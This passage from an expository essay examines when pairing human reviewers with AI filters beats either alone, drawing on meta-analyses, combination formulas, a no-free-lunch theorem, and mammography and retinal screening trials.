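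### Complacency and shared prejudice

Macnish concedes that operators may become complacent, and the experiments on automation bias support this. Macnish also concedes that prejudice can affect the software as well as the operator.

One of Macnish's examples is software that determines whether a bag is unattended or has been left with a friend. It must infer from people's movements who is together. But people move differently in different places. The average walking speed, for example, is 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada. Software tuned to Western crowds might fail to detect that two travellers from elsewhere are together, and report their bag as abandoned.

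Macnish describes three possible outcomes when an operator reviews such flags. The operator may notice the pattern and report it, or may share the prejudice, so that nobody notices. The operator may also overrule a correct flag because of their own prejudice, for instance by dismissing a flag on a middle-aged shoplifter because they believe only teenagers shoplift.

Shared prejudice is a form of correlated error that can arise unintentionally. If operators mostly film teenagers, most of the shoplifters on film will be teenagers, and software trained on those films will learn to flag teenagers. When the operator later agrees with the software, this looks like independent confirmation, although the operators' habits produced both judgments. Macnish argues that a prejudice is easier to correct in software than in many operators, since one update changes the whole system. That's plausible, but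 somebody has to discover the prejudice first, and a reviewer who shares it is less likely to notice it.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected every experiment they could find from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. From 5,126 search results they kept 74 papers, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

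The experiments measured success in different units, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also corrects slightly for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the difference. If test scores typically vary by 10 percentage points from person to person, a g of 0.5 means that the pair scored 5 points higher than the baseline, and a g of −0.5 means that it scored 5 points lower.

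The pairs did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever partner was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On the imaginary test, the average pair would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better partner. The researchers found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people, so the gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

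Synergy varied widely between studies, and almost 98% of that variation reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Synergy averaged −0.27 on tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of answers, as a reviewer does. It averaged 0.19 on tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, though that figure could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

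The result depended strongly on which partner was better alone. The pair beat both partners when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Part of this reversal follows from the definition of synergy, which requires the pair to beat its more accurate member. If the person is more accurate, the pair only has to do better than the person working alone, and AI advice usually helps people do that. If the AI is more accurate, the person has to improve on its decisions, because copying them can only match its accuracy. The result still matters to anyone buying a filter, because as the software improves, more tasks fall into the group where pairs have done worse than the computer alone.

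More recent findings are mostly similar. Vaccaro and Almaatouq (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, introduced a version of the meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear. In October 2026 it still showed pairs doing better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception: people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which suggests that the conversation helped them think. This result may not apply to a reviewer who sees only a flag and a score, with no conversation, or to models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

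### Hotel reviews and birds

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the reversal especially clearly, because the screen layout, source of participants and AI accuracy were the same for each task.

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People working alone were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but together they still made four more mistakes per 100 reviews than the AI alone. A manager who had never tested the AI alone would probably miss this and consider the combination a success.

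With the birds, advice of the same quality raised people's accuracy by nine points. If the errors of the people and the AI were independent, the person would be wrong and the AI right in about 14% of cases (19% × 73%). That would be the most people could gain by choosing between the two answers, and they gained about two-thirds of it.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That fits both results. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell when the AI has judged it wrongly. They would have done best to follow the AI every time, which would have made their involvement unnecessary.

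### Advice is not a division of labour

In more than 95% of the combinations in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In Macnish's fourth premise, the person and the AI instead do different parts of the work. Only three of the experiments fixed in advance which parts went to each. Their average g was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large gain or a considerable loss.

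The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is better evidence for dividing the cases between people and the computer. Dividing them by score produced synergy, with slightly better results than the computer alone, while people who saw the score and decided every case did slightly worse.

Flag-only review is partly a division of labour, because the computer alone decides the unflagged cases. But the reviewer sees the computer's verdict on every flagged case and may overrule it, as participants could in most of the experiments. The discouraging results therefore apply to the flagged cases. They apply less where the reviewer has information that the filter lacked, since few laboratory tasks give people such information.

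### Reviewers who never learn the answer

Another reply is that the participants had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. In a typical study, people attended one session, judged about 30 cases without practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave people the correct answer after each case.

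| | Average g against the better partner | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations may help people only when feedback on case after case lets them check whether such explanations tend to accompany right answers. Without feedback, explanations may simply make the AI more persuasive. But none of the studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so something else about the studies that gave feedback could explain the difference. The most encouraging row rests on only 24 of the 370 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero.

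Real reviewers often work under conditions closer to the studies without feedback. A moderator who dismisses a flag seldom learns whether the post was a threat. An organisation could tell reviewers the outcome when something such as a biopsy or a fraud investigation later settles a case. But feedback on every case can worsen the prevalence effect, so it would probably be more useful to give feedback only on cases where the reviewer and the filter disagreed.

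### Averaging two independent judgements

The best evidence for synergy comes from studies in which the person never sees the computer's answer. The person and the computer judge the case separately, and a formula combines the two judgements.

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 57 professional face examiners 20 difficult pairs of photographs and three months to decide whether each pair showed the same person. The examiners rated each pair from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same). The researchers rescaled an algorithm's similarity scores to the same range and averaged each score with an examiner's rating of the same pair.

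The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The median examiner had an AUC of 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. When the researchers averaged that algorithm's scores with those of one examiner at a time, the median AUC rose to 1.0, higher than for two examiners together. Averaging an examiner's scores with those of the weakest algorithm, which was no better than the students in the study, did not improve accuracy.

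The test was small. With 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, there are only 96 comparisons to get right, so a perfect score is less remarkable than it sounds. By comparison, UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), by a co-author of both studies, reports that the average person reviewing an algorithm's list of candidates chose the wrong face 40% of the time. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the arrangement can't explain the whole gap. Even so, an examiner who rates a pair before seeing the algorithm's score can't be swayed by it, and no one has to choose between the two judgments.

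### How much a weaker partner can add

The gain from combining two judgements depends on how good each partner is and how far their judgements overlap. Suppose that each partner gives every case a score, and define a partner's strength as the distance between its average scores for bad and harmless cases, measured in standard deviations. If h is the person's strength, m is the computer's and r is the correlation between their scores within each group, then a formula that Steyvers and colleagues derive for their model gives the strength of the best possible combination:

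combined strength = √((h² + m² − 2rhm) ÷ (1 − r²))

It assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. Take an examiner with an AUC of 0.93 and an algorithm with 0.96, which correspond to strengths of about 2.09 and 2.48. Converted back to AUC, the best combination achieves:

| Correlation between their scores | AUC of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 |
| 0.4 | 0.974 |
| 0.7 | 0.963 |
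| 0.84 | 0.960 |

The weaker partner stops adding anything when the correlation reaches the ratio of the weaker strength to the stronger. For the examiner and the algorithm, that ratio is 2.09 ÷ 2.48, or 0.84. A person who is nearly as good as the computer can make many of the same mistakes and still help, but a person who is much worse helps only if their judgements are almost unrelated to the computer's.

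*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) averaged the judgments of each of 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, with those of an algorithm that had an AUC of 0.947. The further apart the person and the algorithm were in accuracy, the less they gained from averaging. People whose AUC was up to 0.092 below the algorithm's generally improved on its result, and most people below that limit made it worse. About a quarter of the pairs did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst fell to 0.874. Averaging only the people within the limit with the algorithm, and using the algorithm alone in place of the others, raised the mean AUC from 0.962 to 0.969 and removed the bad results. The researchers chose the limit using the same data, so the gain would probably be a little smaller with new people.

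On a second test the limit was 0.188, so no single figure applies to every case. The limit also depends on how the two judgments are combined. A plain average gives a poor judge the same weight as a good one. With a correlation of 0.4, the model above predicts that plain averaging starts to reduce accuracy when the person is about 0.085 below this algorithm, which is close to the limit the researchers observed on the first test. With the best weights, people with an AUC as low as about 0.74 could still improve the result slightly.

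Asking people how sure they are also helps. In the picture experiment, Steyvers and colleagues combined one person's answers with one network's. For the most distorted pictures, the pair was right 63.6% of the time when the formula used only the two answers, and 74.8% when it also used how confident each was and allowed for the mistakes each tended to make. Many review screens offer only "approve" and "reject", so they don't record how sure the reviewer was.

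The weights given to the person and the filter have to be estimated. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the theory treats the partners' abilities and correlation as known, and argues that uncertainty about them may be one reason synergy is hard to achieve in practice.

### What the "no free lunch" theorem rules out

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no rule for combining the person's and the computer's probabilities is safe, even when both probabilities are honest. This applies to averaging the two and to following whichever is more confident, so a clever rule does not remove the need to measure.

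The theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions judged by the share of correct answers, and it assumes that each partner is calibrated. The rule bases its decision only on the partners' probabilities and uses no randomness. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the worse partner in every possible situation. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same partner, except possibly when another partner is completely certain.

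In an invented example of how things go wrong, two stations have 100 bags each, and at both stations a computer and a guard estimate the chance that a bag is abandoned.

| Estimates | Bags at each station | Abandoned at station A | Abandoned at station B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 90% | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Computer says 90%, guard says 20% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Guard says 90%, computer says 20% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
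| Both say 20% | 45 | 10 | 5 |

At both stations, the computer and the guard each give 50 bags a 90% chance of being abandoned, and 45 of those are. Each gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of those are. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated, and each is right about 85 bags out of 100, with five false positives and ten misses. Testing the computer alone or the guard alone could not reveal any difference between the two stations.

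Averaging the two estimates gives 55% whenever the partners disagree, so the rule treats the bag as abandoned. This is always right at station B, where the pair gets 90 bags right, but always wrong at station A, where the pair gets only 80 right, fewer than either partner alone. Following the more confident partner gives the same results. Treating every disputed bag as harmless would get 90 right at station A and 80 at station B.

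The theorem rules out any rule for combining the two partners' judgements that is guaranteed to work in every situation. Synergy is still possible, and need not be rare. Peng and colleagues describe two ways around the theorem. One is to know that the partners' judgements are independent, which nobody can usually guarantee for a person and a computer. The other is to collect cases with both judgements and the right answer, and learn from them which judgement to trust and when. At the two stations, a record of what became of the disputed bags would show which judgement to trust.

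It is also useful to let either the person or the filter make all the decisions, with the other stepping in only when certain. For example, a reviewer might cancel a flag only when the supposed gun is plainly a bag of crisps. This is safe only if the reviewer is always right when certain. Being 95% confident isn't enough, because the 5% of cases where the reviewer is wrong may be the ones where the computer disagrees.

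The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a reviewer who can bring in new information by looking at the case again. But it does suggest that eliminating automation bias would not be enough, because even a perfectly level-headed person who is shown only a probability can't know how it relates to their own estimate.

### Testing for synergy on one's own cases

One set of records can test all the conditions for synergy. The records come from a sample of cases whose right answers are known or can be found out. Reviewers first judge each case without the filter's output and say how sure they are, then see the output and make a final decision. The record for each case includes the filter's score, the reviewer's first judgement and the final decision.

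The first question is whether the reviewer knows anything that the filter doesn't. The way to find out is to compare cases with about the same filter score, because a reviewer with high overall accuracy may be right only about the cases that the filter also gets right. Suppose the filter gives 200 cases a score of about 40%, and 80 of them are bad. If the reviewer calls 100 of them bad, and 60 of those are bad compared with 20 of the other 100, the reviewer has noticed something that the score leaves out. If 40 in each group are bad, the reviewer's opinion adds nothing at that score. In that case, better information, such as a customer's history, or a different reviewer might help.

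The next step is to measure how far the errors overlap by counting how often the filter and the reviewer's first judgement are both wrong, separately for bad and harmless cases, and comparing each count with the number expected if their errors were independent. If the reviewer gives ratings instead of a yes or no, the two strengths and the correlation should also be calculated. For the pair to beat either alone, the correlation should be clearly below the ratio of the weaker strength to the stronger.

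The next step is to check the cases where the person and the computer disagreed. Campagner and colleagues proved that the pair can beat either partner alone only if each partner is right in most of the disagreements where its answer becomes the final one. When the computer is the more accurate partner, only the disagreements settled in the person's favor need checking. The researchers applied this rule to seven sets of medical records in which clinicians judged first and then saw a computer's opinion. In three sets, the pair was more accurate than either alone, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the computer. In the other four, the computer was more accurate, and the clinicians were wrong in most of the disagreements where they kept their own answer.

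Two of the seven show the difference between good and bad overruling:

| | Knee scans | Video clips of bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| Computer alone | 80% | 73% |
| Final decision | 77% | 80% |
| Clinicians kept their answer when they were right and the computer wrong | 91% | 64% |
| Clinicians kept their answer when they were wrong and the computer right | 84% | 23% |

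The radiologists who read the knee scans kept their own opinion almost regardless of whether it was right. The endoscopists who watched the clips changed their minds more often, sometimes wrongly, but they were nearly three times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. Trusting the computer more would have brought the radiologists closer to its 80%, but to beat it they would have needed a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

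A simple count of disputes can hide a high miss rate, so it helps to weight each one by the harm that a wrong decision would do. A small sample can also mislead. If 60 of 100 overrulings were right, the true share could be from about 50% to 69%.

The final step is to compare the combination of person and filter against each alone, in real work. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends doing this with randomised experiments, because organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. The filter alone should be tested at the threshold that works best without a person, which may differ from the best threshold when a person checks its flags. Otherwise the combination may do better only because the filter's threshold was badly chosen. Bad cases should also be as rare in the trial as in ordinary work, because of the prevalence effect.

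The pattern of passes and failures suggests what to change. If reviewers add information but overrule the filter at the wrong times, a formula can combine their first judgements with the filter's scores, or the organisation can divide the cases between reviewers and filter by score. If reviewers add information only about certain kinds of case, such as posts in a dialect that the filter handles badly, they should get only those cases. If they add nothing at any score, spending on a second or better filter will probably help more than spending on more of their time.

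## Comparing the arrangements in medical screening

Breast cancer screening is one of the few fields in which researchers have compared several of these arrangements in everyday practice. Four studies published since 2023 together cover more than 600,000 women. A round of screening finds cancer in only about five to seven of every thousand women.

The usual arrangement in Europe is double reading. Two radiologists look at each mammogram without knowing each other's verdict. If both think it normal, the woman gets a letter saying so. If either sees something suspicious, the scan goes to a consensus discussion, in which radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more imaging. If the suspicion remains after that, she has a biopsy.

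Double reading is therefore an either-flag rule followed by confirmation. The discussion can correct a false flag before the woman hears of it, but a cancer that both readers miss usually goes undetected until the next screening round or until the woman notices a lump.

### Four ways to do the first reading

Dembrower and colleagues ran the ScreenTrustCAD trial at one Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the scans of 55,581 women without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three flagged a scan, it went to the discussion. Because the hospital followed up every flag, the researchers could work out what would have happened if only some of the three had done the first reading.

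| First reading by | Scans flagged | Healthy women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,447 | 269 |

Screening with AI in place of one of the two radiologists found 11 more cancers and recalled 84 fewer healthy women. The radiologist and AI raised 21% more flags than two radiologists, probably because people and software flag different things, but the extra flags were dismissed in discussion. For every 100,000 women screened, the change would save 100,000 readings and add about 1,560 discussions. The hospital has since made the change, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

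Adding AI while keeping both radiologists found the most cancers but led to nearly 50% more discussions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a similar gain in Aberdeen, where AI helped find 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine screening.

With AI as the only first reader, screening found four fewer cancers than with two radiologists and recalled 764 fewer healthy women. The difference in cancers could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% fewer to 4% more. Dembrower and colleagues call the result "non-inferior", meaning that they could rule out a loss of more than 15%, a margin they had chosen in advance. A system that found 10% fewer cancers than two radiologists could also meet this standard.

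The name "AI alone" is misleading, because this was flag-only review. Radiologists discussed all 3,162 flags and dismissed 2,301 of them. If the AI had recalled everyone it flagged, it would have called back 2,916 women in whom nobody found cancer, more than twice as many as were called back with two radiologists and a discussion.

That comparison puts the software at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers had set its threshold for work alongside a radiologist. A higher threshold would reduce false positives but miss more cancers, and the trial does not report how many more. In a Californian study, AI working alone had a recall rate almost twice that of the radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*. The same AI was nearly always right when it called a scan normal, but a high figure is expected when so few of the people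 screened have cancer. In Stockholm, calling every scan normal would have been right about 99.5% of the time.

### What the discussion knew

The low number of healthy recalls may also owe something to the two radiologists whom the AI-only arrangement would do without. In the trial they had read every scan, and the people in the discussion knew what they had decided. Subtracting the rows of the table from one another shows how the discussion treated flags from different sources:

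| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 | 227 |
| Only AI | 1,898 | 87 | 19 |
| Only radiologists | 2,840 | 855 | 23 |

Of the women flagged only by radiologists, 30% were recalled after the discussion, compared with under 5% of those flagged only by the AI. But among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 2.7% of those flagged only by radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives a similar contrast, 22% for the AI alone and 3.4% for a single radiologist.

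Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists were inclined to dismiss a flag when they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. If so, some of the 1,811 women whose AI-only flags they dismissed may have had cancer. If the radiologists had been stricter with each other's flags and more lenient with the AI's during discussion, they might have found more cancers with fewer recalls.

If the AI did the first reading alone, nobody in the discussion could tell these 1,898 scans from the other 1,264. If radiologists then recalled 30% of the 1,898, the same share as for scans flagged only by radiologists, they would call back up to about 480 more healthy women, for a total of about 1,100. That is still fewer than the 1,379 under double reading, but the reduction is much smaller than the one in the trial's table.

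### Cancers that nobody verified

The Stockholm results do not count missed cancers. Doctors took biopsies from 414 women, all of whom a first reader had flagged and who were recalled after the discussion. They had no good reason to biopsy the 49,579 women whom nobody had flagged, although some of those women surely had cancer.

Researchers who verify only the positives don't learn how many cancers were present, so they can't calculate sensitivity. If there were 300 cancers among the 55,581 women, the sensitivity was 83% with two radiologists and 82% with AI as the only first reader. If there were 400, the figures were 62.5% and 61.5%. The ratio between the two is 246 to 250 in either case, so researchers can still rank the arrangements by sensitivity.

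This problem affects the false positive rate much less. Almost all of the women were healthy, so 1,379 wrong recalls give a rate of 2.5% whether there were 300 cancers or 400.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists and an AI system read the scans of 15,356 German women. They report a sensitivity of 100% for all three together (115 of 115 cancers), but this figure had to be 100% because those 115 are the cancers that the three together found.

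The relative results agree well with Stockholm's. In the German study, AI as the only first reader would have found 102 cancers and recalled 322 healthy people, compared with 105 and 584 for two radiologists.

Counting cancers also treats them as equally dangerous. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were luminal A-like, a less aggressive type. Four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The AI caught eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers in the study, and the average radiologist caught about ten. Chance could explain a gap of two, but if it is real, an arrangement could find as many cancers as before and still leave patients worse off.

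### Waiting for the misses to appear

Researchers can also look for missed cancers by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. This count is an imperfect measure of misses. According to estimates in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), only 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the earlier scan. The count also leaves out slow cancers that cause no symptoms before the next round.

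The length of follow-up can change measured sensitivity a great deal. In Lehnen's study, which counted only cancers found at screening, the average radiologist working alone had a sensitivity of 76.5%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months and reports a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first reader and 54.1% for Google's AI. The longer follow-up gave far more cancers time to appear and count as misses, so the first reader's lower figure is unlikely to mean that British radiologists are that much worse.

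ScreenTrustCAD can't use interval cancers to compare its four arrangements, because once the hospital had treated a cancer that only the AI had flagged, nobody could find out whether it would have appeared later under ordinary double reading. Comparing interval cancers requires two separate groups of women.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, with two years of follow-up. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious spots on the images.

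| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, so about 1.5% of healthy women in each group were wrongly recalled. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, for example 338 ÷ 420. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

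ecancer presents the 12% drop in interval cancers as a finding, but a difference of 11 cancers is well within chance. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. What the trial does establish is that interval cancers did not rise by 20% or more, which was the margin its designers had set.

The higher sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031) but is harder to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet 65 more were found in the AI group. Some of these were probably present in the standard group too, but still undetected after two years. If all 65 were, the standard group's sensitivity was 262 ÷ 420, or 62%. Others may have been cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and detecting these is called overdiagnosis. If all 65 were overdiagnosed and are excluded, the AI group's sensitivity falls to 77%,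 only three points above the standard group's. As Sánchez notes, none of MASAI's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI changed both the number of readers and the help they got, so it can't show which change mattered. The computer also didn't decide anything about a patient. In MASAI, a low score meant that one person looked at a case instead of two, while under the cost rule for thresholds it can mean that no person does. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

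### When radiologists choose whether to use it

PRAIM, the largest of the four studies, covers 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists decided for each scan whether to use the AI (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for scans it rated as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these scans normal, an alert showed the suspicious region and prompted a second look, so radiologists made their first judgment before seeing the warning.

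After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it found 5.7. Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The adjustment matters because radiologists did not choose at random when to use the AI. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The raw detection rates differed only slightly, at 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis, and gave most weight to sets of radiologists who read similar scans both with and without AI. They also tested the method on a placebo comparison, in which AI could have had no effect, and found almost no effect. That is reassuring, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than MASAI that the AI caused the improvement. It is better evidence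 that the result doesn't depend on one hospital or one make of scanner.

The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of those cases. These changes led to 541 recalls, which found 204 cancers, a much higher proportion than recalls usually find. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the alerts that radiologists rejected.

The scans tagged normal are better evidence of whether a person is needed. In the AI group, radiologists read 154,891 of these scans, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. They found about one cancer per 7,700 scans and recalled 94 healthy women for each cancer found.

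In the group without AI, radiologists found more cancers among such scans, 2.3 per 10,000 compared with 1.3 in the AI group. People may read less carefully once software has classified a scan as normal, a form of automation bias. But radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women, and with only 45 cancers across both groups, the difference might be chance.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. They assumed that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they had in the study.

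### Leaving the low-risk scans unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this kind of clearance. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two strategies to the scans of the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and cleared those scoring 1 to 7 by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

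| | Double reading | AI clears low-risk scans |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the process found 30 more cancers. It also recalled roughly 190 more healthy women, or about six for each additional cancer.

According to the paper's abstract, the recall rate did not meet the trial's standard for non-inferiority. The margin was a relative increase of 5%, and the actual increase was 14.8%, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. News reports disagree on this point, and Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, writes that the recall rate achieved non-inferiority.

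In Stockholm, the consensus discussion kept the AI's extra flags from becoming extra recalls. Córdoba's programme has no such stage and recalls a woman if any one reader decides to, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. The prevalence effect may also have contributed. Removing the low-risk scans raised the share showing cancer among those radiologists read from 0.8% to about 2%, which could have made them quicker to flag.

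OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 54 cancers were found only under the AI strategy and 24 only under double reading, which gives the overall gain of 30. The AI had cleared the scans for 11 of these 24 without any radiologist reading them. The other 13 were on scans that radiologists read with the AI's help and cleared.

Clearing scans that nobody has read can only reduce the number of cancers detected, and in this trial it missed at least 11. All of the gain came from the scans that people still read, where AI support added 54 detections and lost 13. The trial is good evidence that automatic clearing and AI support work in combination, but it doesn't show that removing the radiologist improved anything except the workload.

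The saving in readings may still justify missing the 11 cancers. Having two radiologists read all 19,917 scans the AI cleared takes 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional kind of mammogram that fewer than half of the women had, so a programme might use AI clearance only for ordinary mammograms.

The 11 cancers were known only because radiologists were reading every scan under the other strategy. A programme that had actually stopped reading low-risk scans would have learned of them only if they surfaced later. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes Elías-Cabot and colleagues calling for continuous surveillance of the AI's performance before anyone adopts such a workflow.

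### How many scans to clear

The number of missed cancers depends on how many scans the computer clears. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI system to old scans whose outcomes were known and counted the cancers among the scans it scored lowest.

| Scans the AI would clear | Cancers found at screening that it would clear | Interval cancers that it would clear |
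|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 18.9% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 34.5% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 61.6% |

The rate of missed cancers rises as more scans are cleared. Clearing half of the scans would have missed 21 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found. Raising the share cleared from 50% to 70% would have missed 86 more, or one for about every 2,400 additional scans cleared. Raising it from 70% to 90% would have missed another 316, or one for about every 640.

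Radiologists had already passed the scans in the last column, so letting the AI clear them adds no misses compared with current practice. But it gives up the chance that a radiologist with AI support would catch some of the cancers in them. At 70%, the AI would send about two-thirds of the interval cancers to a radiologist, who might still miss them.

### A filter that decides by itself

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, has reached full automation. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people in which an AI system examined pictures of the retina and gave results without a specialist checking them. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets set in advance for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

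These figures are absolute, unlike those from Stockholm. To calculate them, the researchers needed to know the true condition of the patients the system cleared as well as those it flagged. That is much easier in eye screening than in breast screening, because specialists can examine everyone's retina without taking tissue.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At these rates, the system catches 174 of them, misses 26 and wrongly flags 74 healthy patients.

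The same specificity would be unacceptably low in breast screening. About 9.3% of healthy women would be recalled, roughly six times the rate in MASAI, to look for a disease that fewer than one in a hundred women screened has. In eye screening, the disease is more common. Only the decision to refer is automated, so a false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, who can correct the mistake before any treatment.

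The 26 missed patients have no such protection until their next screening. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative. If a specialist would otherwise have examined them, some may lose their sight because of full automation. But if the screened patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, the system finds 174 cases that nobody would have found. The trial compared the system with the true diagnosis, not with a specialist working alone or with the system, so it doesn't show whether involving a person would have reduced the errors.

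### Which person each arrangement removes

A screening program can remove the human reviewer from two decisions, clearing a case and acting on a flagged one. The studies differ in which of these they tested.

| | Cases cleared with no person looking | Flags acted on with no person checking |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI as only first reader | 52,419 of 55,581 | None |
| MASAI | None | None |
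| PRAIM, as carried out | None | None |
| AITIC, AI strategy | 19,917 of 31,301 | None |
| Retinal screening | All | All |

The evidence for automatically clearing low-risk mammograms is fairly good. AITIC and the German and retrospective calculations all suggest a small loss, which AI support for the remaining readings can more than offset. Clearing 94% of scans, as in the Stockholm arrangement, is a bolder step, and the evidence for it comes from a hospital where two radiologists were reading every scan.

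The computer could not recall a woman by itself in any of the four breast screening studies, so they don't show how well a fully automated programme would do. Radiologists in Stockholm dismissed many of the computer's flags, which suggests that false positives would be a serious problem for such a programme at the threshold used there.

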